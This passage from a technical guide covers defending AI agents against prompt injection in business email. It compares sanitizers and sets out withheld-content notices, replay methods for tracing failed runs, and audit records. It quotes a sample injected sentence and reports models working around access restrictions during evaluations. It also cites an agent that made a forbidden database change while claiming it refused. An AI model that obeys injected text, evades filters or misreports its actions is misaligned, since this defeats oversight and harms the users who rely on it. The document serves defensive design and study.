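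### What the sanitizers gained and lost

All three studies tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Each cell below gives the percentage without the sanitizer, then with it. Das and colleagues trained two versions of CommandSans, the second on additional examples that included attacks.

| Sanitizer | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DataFilter** | 42.2 → 0.2 | 81.4 → 79.4 | 46.7 → 72.5 |
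| **CommandSans, first version** | 34.7 → 5.8 | 69.1 → 74.2 | 46.9 → 63.0 |
| **CommandSans, second version** | 34.7 → 3.5 | 69.1 → 77.3 | 46.9 → 63.8 |
| **PISanitizer** | 48 → 3 | 82 → 71 | 40 → 67 |

When the agent was under attack, every sanitizer helped it complete more of its work, because an unprotected agent often abandoned the user's task for the attacker's. With no attack, PISanitizer lowered the agent's task completion by 11 percentage points. Geng and colleagues read the 13 cases where PISanitizer had hurt the agent's work, and in 11 of them the text contained a harmless instruction that the agent needed for the task.

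One of these instructions asked for payment by bank transfer to a given account. The researchers point out that such a request is hard to judge without knowing whether the account is legitimate, which the text alone doesn't show. They suggest asking a person to confirm sensitive steps such as payments, or checking the instruction against security rules. The sanitizer would then only locate instructions, which would be judged by a person or against the rules, using more information than the text provides.

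How much harmless text a sanitizer removes depends heavily on the kind of text. On long articles, reports and code with no attack, PISanitizer removed less than one token per document on average, and the agent's scores didn't change. Business mail contains far more instructions than those documents do, so a company should test a sanitizer on its own mail before relying on a low figure from other kinds of text.

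The table is a poor guide to which sanitizer is best. With no defence, GPT-4o completed from 69% to 82% of the tasks, depending on the study. Das and colleagues also tested a sanitizer trained to remove only malicious text, and with no attack present it appeared to raise the agent's completion rate from 69% to 79%. Deleting text from harmless tool outputs is unlikely to help that much, so differences of ten points may be partly chance. The case-by-case reading of PISanitizer's losses is better evidence because it identifies a cause.

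CommandSans performed less well with other models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and no attack, the agent completed 11 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks when using the first version and 5 fewer when using the second. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed 4 fewer with either version. Claude had followed only 5% of the attacks without a sanitizer, so there was little for CommandSans to prevent. Under attack, Claude completed slightly fewer tasks with the sanitizer than without it. A company whose model already resists attacks well may therefore gain little from cutting text and still lose some legitimate content.

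DataFilter's small loss on AgentDojo may not apply to long documents either. Geng and colleagues tested it by having a model match a summary to one of 30 Wikipedia paragraphs. With no attack, the score fell from 1.0 to 0.33. They were testing a competitor to their own method, and DataFilter's developers designed it mainly for shorter texts, but the drop is too large to ignore. Attacks can also succeed far more often than the low rates in the table suggest. In a worst-case test by DataFilter's developers, 83% of attacks still succeeded.

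### Delivering the text with a warning

In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic's scanner leaves flagged tool output intact and adds a warning that the agent should treat the text as suspect and return to the user's request.

This choice is easier to defend because a second classifier checks risky actions before they run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool outputs, so injected text can't influence it directly. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, it blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had allowed. Anthropic gives no figures for the scanner or for how often an agent obeys an injection despite the warning.

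The company treats subagents' work the same way. A subagent is an agent that does part of a job for another agent, and it may read an injection halfway through. When it finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did. If something looks wrong, the software adds a security warning to the top of the results and still delivers them. If the purchasing agent had a subagent read 200 supplier emails, a suspicious step while reading one would not waste the work on the other 199.

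A company that copies the warning without the check on actions gets much less protection. If the purchasing agent can change a supplier's bank details without approval, a warning leaves the decision to a model that has just read the attacker's text. The warning is a reasonable choice if the software requires the buyer to approve every such change, although the agent may still neglect its task after reading an injection.

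### "Withheld" and "not found"

If the filter withholds something from the agent, the reply needs a different status from that of an empty search. The designers of two internet systems faced the same problem when courts and network operators began blocking websites.

A web server answers each request with a three-digit status code, such as 404 when it can't find the page. A server that blocks a page under a court order could also return 404, but the reader would then conclude that the page didn't exist. Bray (2016) therefore defined a separate code, 451, for "Unavailable For Legal Reasons". A 451 reply should explain who demanded the block, under what law, and which people and pages it covers.

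The reply can also include a "blocked-by" link, which identifies the organisation that carries out the block rather than the one that ordered it. A company's filter should make the same distinction, because the buyer needs to reach the administrator who can release the email, even if the head of security set the policy.

A fixed code also lets outsiders count what is missing. According to Elektor Magazine, Lumen and Article 19 wanted to search the web for code 451 to build a catalogue of censorship. An auditor could search an agent's record for a "withheld" code in the same way, which would be much harder if every filter worded its notices differently. However, the absence of a code doesn't prove that nothing was withheld. Bray warns that some authorities may forbid a server to disclose a demand to block content. An auditor likewise has to confirm that the filter sends a notice every time.

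The domain name system, or DNS, translates a website's name into a numerical address. A DNS server that blocks a site can simply reply that the name doesn't exist. *Extended DNS Errors*, by Kumari, Hunt and colleagues, defines a way for the server to add the reason. The standard has separate codes for "Blocked" (15), "Censored" (16), "Filtered" (17) and "Prohibited" (18). The first three show whether the block was wanted by the server's operator, an outside authority or the user who sent the request. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes these standards, is still developing the idea in *Structured DNS Error* (2026), a draft on how to present the details.

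The extra DNS codes don't change how software handles the original reply, so older programs continue to work. A developer can likewise add a detail code to an agent's tools and keep the existing error flag, so a program that doesn't recognise the new code still detects the failure.

For the purchasing agent, four statuses would cover most cases:

| What happened | Status | What the agent can truthfully report |
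|---|---|---|
| **The search ran and matched nothing** | Success, no matches | The search found no supplier mail |
| **The filter withheld a message** | Error, withheld | A message arrived that the agent has not read |
| **The filter cut part of a message** | Error, incomplete | The agent has read only part of a message |
| **The mail server did not answer** | Error, unavailable | The agent could not check the mail |

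Only the last of these errors is a good reason to repeat the call, and without a detail code the agent can't tell it from the other two.

### Writing the notice

The simplest bad notice for the supplier's email is the word "[REDACTED]" with a status of "ok". The experiments on missing content showed that a model may treat such a placeholder as the answer. Another bad notice gives too much information:

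```
status: ok
PROMPT INJECTION (score 0.97, limit 0.90) in "Stock release":
"Please confirm by Friday or we release the stock."
Reply RELEASE to deliver this message.
```

This notice repeats the sentence that the filter removed, so it would have delivered a real injection to the agent. It includes the score and the limit, which are no use to the agent and would help an attacker who saw them. It also states a guess as fact and lets the agent itself release the message, which an injection elsewhere in the mail could persuade it to do.

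A better notice looks like this:

```
status:     error
code:       withheld_by_filter
source:     address on file for supplier 0417
received:   1 December 2026, 08:12
missing:    the whole message
reason:     possible instructions to an AI system
reference:  W-20483
release:    the buyer can open the original in the mailbox
next step:  report this message to the buyer as unread
```

The error status prevents the reply from looking like a successful search. The source and time let the buyer judge how urgent the message is. One from a supplier with an open order is worth checking the same day, while one from an unknown address can probably wait.

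The notice should include nothing from the flagged email, not even the subject line, attachment names or sender's display name, because the sender writes all of them. The software can instead compare the sender's address with the company's list of suppliers and give the supplier's number. A matching address doesn't prove who sent the email, so the software reports only that the address is on file.

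The reason should come from a short fixed list. Some sanitizers have a model write an explanation of what it removed. This is useful to an administrator but risky to show the agent, because the model has just read the suspect text and may quote it. The word "possible" also matters, because the agent may repeat the reason to the buyer, who shouldn't accuse a supplier of an attack over a false alarm.

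An administrator can use the reference number in the notice to look up the score and the original text in the filter's log, but the agent doesn't need either.

Releasing flagged content has to go through a person. In this example the email is still in the mailbox, so the buyer can open it without help. If the mail gateway had quarantined it, the notice would have to name the administrator who can release it. After reading the email, the buyer should tell the agent in their own words what to do, such as "Confirm the order with supplier 0417." If the buyer pastes the email into the conversation, the agent will receive the sender's text as though the buyer had written it.

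When one tool output contains ten emails and one is flagged, the agent may ignore the nine good ones if the software gives the whole output an error status. It is better for the tool to list the messages first and then fetch each one separately, so that nine calls succeed and only the call for the flagged email returns the notice.

A sanitizer that cuts one sentence from a message needs both a notice and a marker at the gap. CommandSans can place the marker easily because it labels every token it removes. DataFilter produces a new text without labels, so the software has to compare the new text with the original to find the gap. The marker should contain the reference number and say that the filter removed text there. The notice can warn the agent that the message may still need a reply.

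An attacker can write a fake notice into an email, perhaps with a false address for releasing messages. The software should therefore put real notices in the status part of the reply, where no sender can write, and the agent should have standing instructions to treat any notice in the body of a message as fake. The software can also send each real notice directly to the buyer.

### Three objections to notices

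A notice with a broad reason and no score adds little to what attackers can already learn about what the filter catches, though security staff may worry that it helps them. An attacker who asks an agent to send an email can see whether the email arrives, and can test many of the detectors that companies use, because their developers offer them for download. A notice to the agent or the buyer doesn't go to the sender of the flagged content. The agent could pass it on in a reply, but the software can prevent this by blocking any outgoing message that contains a reference number. During an investigation of a particular attacker, the company might send notices only to the administrator, but it should set an end date for the exception.

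The second objection is that notices add clutter. The agent can handle a few extra lines, but a buyer who sees 12 notices every working day will soon stop reading them. The software can combine the notices into one line at the end of the agent's report, such as "Three messages withheld, one from a supplier with an open order," with a link to the details. If there are still too many notices, the threshold is probably too low or the detector too inaccurate, and turning the notices off would not reduce the number of messages withheld.

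The third and more serious objection is that an agent that knows something is missing may try to get it another way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions when it should have stopped. Of the four kinds of behaviour in the October report, one involved a restriction on access to data, and another involved limits in the tool Claude used to fetch web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

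The report shows that a capable model may try to get around a restriction. These restrictions weren't filter notices, so the report doesn't show how often a notice would have this effect. After a notice, a purchasing agent with several tools might open the withheld email through a different mail function, or ask the supplier to send it again as an attachment.

Some searching is still useful, because another permitted source may have the answer. The notice should therefore distinguish the fact the agent needs from the text the filter withheld. The agent may look up the supplier's deadline in the order system, but it may not try to get the email another way.

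When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer way rather than work around the block. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and calls in the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. This limit matters because the instruction alone may not be enough.

Every tool that can read the mailbox should use the same filter, so that the agent can't retrieve a withheld item by switching tools. The software can also count attempts to fetch a withheld item and alert the buyer after the third. These measures are still needed if the filter removes items silently, because an agent that can't find an expected message from a supplier may also try other tools, and without a notice it has no instruction to stop.

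### Choosing by stakes and recoverability

What to do with flagged content depends on how much harm the agent could do without anyone's approval if it obeyed an injection, and on whether someone could recover a legitimate message before the delay mattered.

| | Someone can recover the content in time | Nobody can recover it in time, or no other copy exists |
|---|---|---|
| **An injection could do little harm** | Deliver it with a warning | Deliver it with a warning |
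| **An injection could do serious harm** | Replace it with a marker, notify the user and let the agent continue | Save a copy, alert a person at once and pause any step that depends on it |

Stopping the whole task is justified if the agent already seems to be following an injection, or if all the remaining work depends on the flagged item. Cutting the flagged text suits long documents that remain useful without a sentence or two, provided the software marks the gap. It is a poor choice for short business emails, which may lose their only request. Dropping an item without a notice isn't the best choice in any of these cases.

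If the purchasing agent only drafts replies for the buyer to send, it should receive the supplier's email with a warning. If it sends replies and changes orders on its own, the filter should withhold the email and send a notice. A notice on Tuesday morning gives the buyer three days to open the mailbox before the Friday deadline. If the email arrives on Friday afternoon, after the buyer has gone home, the notice has to go to someone still at work.

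## Finding out whether a filter caused a failed task

The supplier has sold the parts to someone else, and the buyer wants to know why the purchasing agent never confirmed the order. A developer opens the agent's log for that morning and finds the buyer's request, a successful call to the mail tool, nine emails and a final report that no supplier needed a reply. The detector had removed a tenth email, from the supplier, before the software logged the tool's output. Each logged step follows sensibly from the one before, so the developer can't tell from the log that an email is missing.

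The developer may conclude that the model overlooked a message, that the prompt should have mentioned deadlines, or that the mail tool searched badly. A new model, prompt or search wouldn't restore the email, but it might seem to work because the next week's supplier mail may contain nothing that the detector flags.

### Failures between the tool and the agent

In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited ToolUniverse, a toolkit that connects agents to scientific databases. They call a failure silent if the tool call appears to succeed, the result is not good enough for the task, and neither the agent nor the user learns of the problem. For example, a database may return its first 1,000 records out of 10,000, and the agent may present them as "the records". The researchers call this silent amplification, because the agent turns a limit in the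 tool into a false claim of completeness.

They sorted failures by where each one began. An API is the interface through which other programs use a database, and a wrapper is the code that adapts the API for an agent. The last column of the table adds a rough equivalent for supplier mail.

| Where the failure begins | Example from the audit | Equivalent in supplier mail |
|---|---|---|
| **The database itself** | It lists a genome database as a habitat | The gateway quarantined the email |
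| **The API lacks a function** | An analysis exists only on the website | The mail system offers programs no access to shared mailboxes |
| **The API omits some data** | The organism's name is blank, though the website shows it | The search leaves out spam |
| **The wrapper lacks a function** | No tool returns the database's overall statistics | The mail tool cannot open attachments |
| **The wrapper omits some data** | It drops a field showing which submissions count towards a classification | The detector removes the request |
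| **The agent cannot use the output** | None confirmed | The thread is too long for the context |
| **The agent misreads the output** | It takes a statistical score for general confidence | The agent reads the request and ignores it |

A developer who has only the agent's log can easily conclude that the agent misread something that was actually removed in the wrapper. Misreadings were uncommon in the audit. The researchers confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases, of which 52 began in an API and 25 in a wrapper. The agent generally reported obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that results might be cut short.

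The 91 failures don't give a general failure rate, because the researchers tested cases where they already suspected a problem. The audit wasn't about security filters, but its method can be used for them too. The researchers compared what the website showed with what the API and the agent's tools returned, instead of relying on the agent's account.

### Methods that read the log

A company with thousands of runs may ask a model to read a failed run's log and name the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested this on systems with several agents working together. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

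Newer methods do much better on artificial failures than on natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to rank the steps of a failed run. It found the exact step in 90.86% of cases on a benchmark with planted errors, but in only 27.06% on one with natural failures. It is more useful for producing a shortlist. On another set of natural failures, its top three steps included the right one 77.78% of the time, compared with 34.6% for a random ranking.

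In long runs, even people struggle to identify the step that caused the failure. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. The best method found the exact step in 24.1% of them. Two people labelling the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time.

All these methods select from the recorded steps, so none can identify a filter that isn't in the log. At best, they might flag the mail tool's output.

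Two studies measured the effect of leaving important text out of the log. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 220 failed runs with complete records of what each agent received and produced. With the complete records, a log-reading agent identified the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases. Without the records of what the agents received, it did so in 19%.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) simulated workflows in which one component picks the wrong record and a later step acts on that choice. With the full log, five models located the original mistake in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. When the content of the faulty decision was blanked out, none of the models located it, and 98.1% of their answers blamed the later step that put the decision into effect. A model investigating the lost order might likewise blame the agent's final report. It would have even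 less evidence to work with, because a silent filter leaves no mark, whereas Zhu and Pu labeled the blanked fields as redacted.

Some models name a cause even when the log doesn't contain enough evidence to identify one. Zhu and Pu built pairs of identical logs from faults that began in different places, so the only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. When the logs were otherwise detailed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 12.5% of cases. No model made this mistake with sparse logs. Instructing the models to rule out other explanations before naming an origin reduced Opus's rate to zero but had no effect on DeepSeek or Qwen.

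A complaint can supply evidence that the log lacks. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from negative user feedback and traces the error back through the recorded steps. In the purchasing example, the supplier's complaint shows that an email existed and roughly when it arrived, which is enough to begin a search outside the log.

### Collect the filter's decisions and compare the texts

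The developer first looks up the run's identifier, a label the software attaches to every step of the run. If the detector stores this identifier with each decision, a single search returns everything the detector removed from that run. A mail gateway acts before the run begins, so the developer has to search its records by sender, recipient and time.

If the detector didn't store its decisions, the developer can rerun the same version on the original tool output with the same threshold. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score each time. A sanitizer built on a language model may produce different output on each run, so its second output is weaker evidence of what it removed the first time.

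The next step is to compare the email in the mailbox, the mail tool's output before filtering, and the text that entered the context. An ordinary text-comparison program should do this, because language models are poor at spotting deletions. The comparison has to use the mailbox as it was that morning, because someone may have moved or deleted messages since then.

If nothing is missing, the developer can stop suspecting the filter. If the filter removed only a newsletter, it probably didn't cause the failure either. A missing request for confirmation is a serious lead but not proof, because the agent might have ignored the request.

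Comparing both sides of a boundary can also reveal faults in the software that carries out an agent's actions. *cua-speedrun* (2026) compared the actions that models requested with those that the software performed. In one case, a model asked to scroll down by five clicks, and the software scrolled up by 600. Anyone who looked only at the screen would probably have blamed the model. All six repetitions of the scrolling test failed before the software was fixed, and all six passed afterwards.

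### Replay the run with and without the filter

To test whether the missing email mattered, the developer restores the situation just before the mail tool's output reached the agent, then reruns the agent from there, sometimes with the filtered output and sometimes with the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that any claim about why an agent failed should rest on this kind of experiment, because someone who only reads a finished log can't distinguish a cause from something that occurred alongside the failure.

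Everything except the email has to be the same in both conditions, including the model version, the prompt and the order system, which must be restored to its state from that morning. If the agent received the original email but the system already showed the parts as sold, the replay would test a situation that never occurred.

A restored copy can differ from the original in ways that are hard to see. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then ran identical copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, the differences disappeared. The developer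 should therefore first repeat the original tool calls unchanged and check that the results match the log.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that hosted models can give different answers even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. Rerunning one step also gives the agent a new chance at every later step, so a harmless change early in the run can appear to fix the run. The developer should therefore compare replays without the filter to replays with it, rather than to the original failed run, so that the agent gets the same new chances in both sets.

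Someone should read the withheld text before the replay, because it may be a real injection. The replay needs a sandbox, a copy of the systems that can't send real emails or orders. Each run needs a fresh copy of the data, or an order confirmed in one run will still be there in the next. The prompt should be the buyer's original request, with no hint that something is missing.

The developer should judge success by whether the order system contains the confirmation, rather than by what the agent reports. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) reports that one family of models made a forbidden change to a database while declaring that it had refused. The order of the agent's steps is also a poor measure of success. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 40.3% of runs with corrupted information took a noticeably different path but reached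 the right answer, while 15.3% looked normal but reached the wrong one.

### Repeat the replay

Replaying a task once with the filter and once without it proves little, because the two runs would often differ even if the filter had no effect. When Kraishan ran the same tasks twice with no fault, the two runs left the simulated systems in the same final state only 63.3% of the time. The figure was 84.4% for the ordinary version of Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.7% for three of the other models.

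Of the four faults Kraishan tested, only the loss of a tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%. The rate stayed near 60% with each of the other three. A developer who treated one clean run as the correct result would have thought all four faults did harm.

A successful replay with the filter on doesn't rule out the filter as the cause either, because an agent's results can vary between runs. Khurdi ran agents repeatedly on tasks where they could do irreversible damage, and no task produced damage every time. For the 13 combinations of model and task that caused damage during development of the test, a single run would have missed the problem 80% of the time on average.

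Suppose the developer replays the supplier case 20 times in each condition, with these invented results:

| | Order confirmed | Order not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| **With the filter** | 6 | 14 |
| **Without the filter** | 16 | 4 |

The success rate is 30% with the filter and 80% without it. If the filter made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about four times in 1,000, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. The true difference is probably between 20 and 70 percentage points.

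The table also helps answer the original question about a single failure. Fourteen runs failed with the filter, but about four would probably have failed without it, so the filter accounts for roughly 10 in 14 such failures, or 71%. The company probably lost the order because of the filter, but the agent might have missed the deadline anyway.

The original failed run doesn't belong in the table. The developer is investigating it because it failed, so counting it would make the filter look worse.

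If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates with and without the filter, the number of runs needed in each condition is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time without the filter, the formula gives these numbers:

| Success with the filter | Difference | Runs in each condition |
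|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 50 points | 12 |
| **50%** | 30 points | 36 |
| **60%** | 20 points | 79 |
| **70%** | 10 points | About 290 |
| **75%** | 5 points | About 1,090 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when samples are small, so 20 runs are safer than 12. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs, but explaining one lost order rarely takes hundreds of runs. If the filter lowered success from 80% to 75%, it would account for a fifth of the failures, so it probably wouldn't be the cause of this one. Small differences matter more when a company is deciding whether to keep a filter that affects thousands of tasks.

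Published advice can make the number of runs needed look smaller than it is. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about nine runs to detect a difference of two percentage points and 36 to detect one point, but each run covers an entire benchmark rather than one task.

Reading the filter's decisions can reveal a fault whose effect is too small for replays to detect. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), an agent's successes in a simulated shop fell from 40 out of 64 to 37 when a gate checked its actions, a difference that could easily be chance. By the formula, confirming a difference of that size would take about 1,700 runs in each condition. The researchers still traced most of the loss to an encoding bug that made the gate block corrected attempts the shop's own tools would have accepted.

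### Change one filter at a time

If several filters were active, the replays without any of them show only that filtering mattered, and the developer still has to find out which filter was responsible. The text comparison shortens the list, because a filter that changed nothing in this run needs no test. This saves many runs, since testing all 32 on-off combinations of five filters would take 640 runs at 20 each.

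Turning off one filter at a time can give the wrong answer if two filters remove the same text. Suppose the company has a detector and a sanitizer, and each would remove the supplier's request. With both on, the agent succeeds in 6 of 20 runs. If the developer turns off only one, the other still removes the request and the result stays about the same, so both filters look harmless. The developer can learn more by starting with both off, where the agent succeeds in 16 runs, and then turning on each one alone.

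Shah's software handles such combinations with the Shapley value, which averages the effect of each change over every order in which the changes could be made. In this example, the first filter the developer turns on reduces successes by ten and the second causes no further loss, so each filter's average share is five lost successes. These shares matter less for a repair than the fact that adding an exception to only one filter would leave the supplier's request blocked.

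Finally, the developer should replay the task several times with every filter on and only the supplier's email restored. If the agent now succeeds about as often as it did with no filters, the loss of that email explains the failure. If it doesn't, another removal probably contributed, and the developer should go back to the text comparison.

### When nothing about the agent has changed

A filter can also make an agent start failing after it has worked for months. The developer finds that the model, prompt and code are unchanged, and may suspect that the model's provider has changed something.

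Office 365 IT Pros warns that Microsoft's Purview rule against external email, which also hides older messages, can suddenly change the answer to the same prompt. On Monday, the buyer might ask which suppliers have announced price increases and get four names. If the buyer asks again on Wednesday, after the rule takes effect, they might get none, although all four emails are still in the inbox.

Repeating the question helps to distinguish a rule from ordinary variation. If the agent used to find the emails in 80% of attempts, the probability of it missing them five times in a row by chance is only about 3 in 10,000. The developer can then ask the administrator which rules changed between Monday and Wednesday.

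A new detector version, a lower threshold or a new layout in the mail tool's output can also cause the filter to block messages that used to arrive. The developer can check a new version without running the agent, by passing the same saved tool outputs through the old and new versions and seeing which ones only the new version flags. If the company rents its detector and can no longer run the old version, it can compare the new scores with those it saved earlier. To check a new layout, the developer can pass the same emails through the current detector in both the old and new formats.

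A filter problem can also disappear before anyone investigates. Suppose a bad detector update causes a task to fail on Wednesday, and the supplier corrects it on Thursday. A replay on Friday will succeed, and the developer may attribute the failure to chance. The replay therefore has to use the detector version, threshold and rules that were active when the task failed.

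## Keeping a record that an auditor can check

To replay the lost supplier order, the developer needed the original email and the detector version, threshold and rules active that morning. An auditor may ask for the same things a year later, after the company has replaced the detector and the buyer has cleared out the mailbox. If the software didn't save them at the time, nobody can reconstruct what the filter did.

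### What the agent's log leaves open

An auditor who has only the agent's log may not be able to tell whether the agent ignored the supplier's request or never received it. In the supplier case, the software logged the mail tool's output after the detector had acted, so the email was missing from the log. Logging the output before the detector acts can also mislead, because the email then appears in full and the auditor may blame the agent for ignoring a message it never received.

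The log has the same weakness when used as evidence of safety. If the agent read nine emails and made no improper payment, there may have been no attack, the filter may have removed an injection, or the model may have read an injection and refused to obey it.

A safety test of a model and a filter together therefore doesn't measure the model. An attack succeeds only if the filter lets it through and the model then obeys, so the share of attacks that succeed is the product of two rates. These figures are invented:

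| | Attacks the filter lets through | Attacks the model obeys, of those it reads | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company A** | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| **Company B** | 60% | 5% | 3% |

The two companies get the same test result, but A depends on its filter and B on its model. If both filters stopped working, about 30% of attacks might succeed at A and 5% at B. These figures are rough, because attacks that get past a filter may differ from the ones it stops. Companies should test the model without the filter, the filter without the model, and both together. They may not be able to isolate the model completely, since a provider's own classifiers can be active during the test.

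In Claude Code's auto mode, an injection succeeds only if the scanner misses it or the agent disregards the scanner's warning, and a second classifier then approves the resulting action. A failed attack on the whole system doesn't show which part stopped it. The result also wouldn't apply to the same model behind another company's filter.

Anthropic hides tool outputs from that second classifier, and also the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk it into approving something. This limited view removes provenance, meaning knowledge of where a value came from. If the agent acts on "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a query result or made it up.

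Anthropic accepts this drawback in exchange for better protection against injections, and it tested the alternatives. When the classifier also read the agent's messages and the tool outputs, it did worse on a test set of actions that exceeded what the user had allowed. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked some actions the user had plainly requested.

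The limited view makes sense for a check that has to resist attackers. But an "allowed" entry in such a classifier's log doesn't prove that an order number or bank account came from a real source. To establish that, an auditor has to search for the value in the text that entered the agent's context.

### What to record for each decision

The filter should write one entry for every item it screens, including those it passes. The entry for the supplier's email might look like this:

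| Field | Example | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference and run** | W-20483, run 7731 | Links the decision to the notice and the agent's log |
| **Item identifier** | The mail system's message ID | Locates the original |
| **Fingerprint** | A code calculated from the text | Confirms that a copy matches what the detector scored |
| **Source** | Mail tool, supplier 0417 | Allows a count of removals by tool or supplier |
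| **Time** | 1 December 2026, 09:03:14 | Places the decision among the agent's steps |
| **Detector version** | Version 4.2, settings file 31 | Allows a rerun under the same conditions |
| **Score and threshold** | 0.97 and 0.90 | Shows what another threshold would have done |
| **Action** | Withheld the whole message | Shows what the agent lost |
| **Notice** | Agent at 09:03, buyer at 09:05 | Establishes who knew, and when |
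| **Later release** | Buyer opened it on 2 December and marked it legitimate | Identifies a corrected mistake |
| **Original** | Mailbox, with a copy until 1 March 2027 | Shows where to read the text, and until when |

The fingerprint is the output of a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Changing one character produces a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to a long text. But anyone can guess a short, predictable text such as "Password updated.", calculate its code and look for a match. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this, if the company keeps the key from people who only need to read the log.

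Exact fingerprints stop matching after even small changes, such as different line breaks in a copy of an email. The software can calculate a second fingerprint after reducing all line breaks and repeated spaces to single spaces. A sanitizer's record needs fingerprints of the text before and after the sanitizer acted, plus the positions of whatever it cut.

Entries for passed items take little space. The purchasing agent in the earlier example reads 12,000 outputs a month, which at one kilobyte per entry takes 12 megabytes. An auditor can use these entries to show that the agent received a message, by matching the fingerprint of the passed text to the text in the agent's context. The filter should also make an entry when it fails to give a score, for example after a timeout, and record whether the software then passed the item unscreened or withheld it.

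An auditor has less reason to trust the log if the people it may embarrass can edit it. A release or correction should be a new entry that refers to the old one, and a department that doesn't run the filter should control the storage. Each entry can also include the fingerprint of the entry before it, so that a later change or deletion causes a mismatch. The auditor should then compare the number of outputs with the number of logged decisions. If the mail tool returned 12,000 outputs and the filter's log has 11,940 decisions, 60 outputs bypassed the filter or their entries are missing.

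### Microsoft's records for Copilot

A company that buys its filter depends on the vendor for these records, and a new control may not produce any. In a June 2025 preview, Microsoft extended to email Copilot's Purview rule for labelled items. According to itelio's *Microsoft Purview* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's notice to administrators, the preview "does not support alerts, audit records, and policy simulation". Simulation lets an administrator see what a rule would affect before enforcing it.

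According to the notice, existing Copilot rules would also extend to email automatically. A company with a rule for labelled files could therefore find that Copilot no longer used certain emails, although nobody there had chosen this and no audit record showed it.

The position is better now. Microsoft supports alerts, notifications and simulation for the rule. Its audit records for Copilot also have three useful fields for each item that Copilot accessed, according to Microsoft:

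- `PolicyDetails` can name the policy that blocked or restricted access.
- `Status` shows whether Copilot's action on the item succeeded.
- `XPIADetected` shows whether Microsoft detected an injection in the item.

Companies that have auditing turned on get these records without further setup. Microsoft keeps them for 180 days by default, but this can vary with the company's licence and settings.

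An administrator can check what the records contain by giving a harmless email a restricted label and asking Copilot a question that only this email answers. The rule's name should then appear in the audit record. The separate rule against external email needs its own test, because a documented field may not be filled in for every control. An email that Defender quarantined at the gateway probably won't appear in Copilot's record, since Copilot had nothing to access. An auditor has to look for it in Defender's records.

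### How long to keep the evidence, and who can read it

Quarantined mail is deleted after 15 days by default, so an email that arrives on 1 December is gone by the middle of the month. The buyer may not learn of the loss until the factory runs out of parts in January. By then an administrator can't release the message, and an auditor can't read it to decide whether the filter made a mistake.

Keeping everything for years creates privacy and security risks. Supplier mail contains names, phone numbers and sometimes bank details or news of an illness. EU data protection law requires companies to limit personal data to what they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A store of withheld messages is also a collection of possible attacks, so no working agent should have access to it.

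The conflict is smaller if the company separates the decisions from the text. A possible arrangement for the manufacturer is:

| What the company keeps | Who can read it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| **The decision log, without any message text** | Administrators, developers and auditors | One year |
| **Copies of withheld text** | Two named reviewers, and an auditor on request | 90 days |
| **A random sample of passed text** | The same reviewers | Until they have checked it |

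The 90 days are only a starting point. The company can get a better figure by using its own complaints to measure how long people usually take to report a problem after an email arrives, then choosing a period that covers nearly all cases. When someone complains, the company should suspend deletion of the items involved until it has settled the complaint. The software should also record each time someone opens a withheld message.

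Deletion has to include every copy. If the company deletes withheld text after 90 days but a developer's debugging log keeps the same text for two years, the deletion does little to protect privacy.

The fingerprint remains useful after the text is gone, because the supplier probably still has the email it sent and the auditor can calculate a fingerprint from that copy. A match shows that the detector scored this text on 1 December. If the fingerprints differ, the supplier's copy may have been altered, or its formatting may have changed in a way the software didn't allow for. The company can link the fingerprint to a particular sender, so the fingerprint may count as personal data and needs a deletion date too.

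### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

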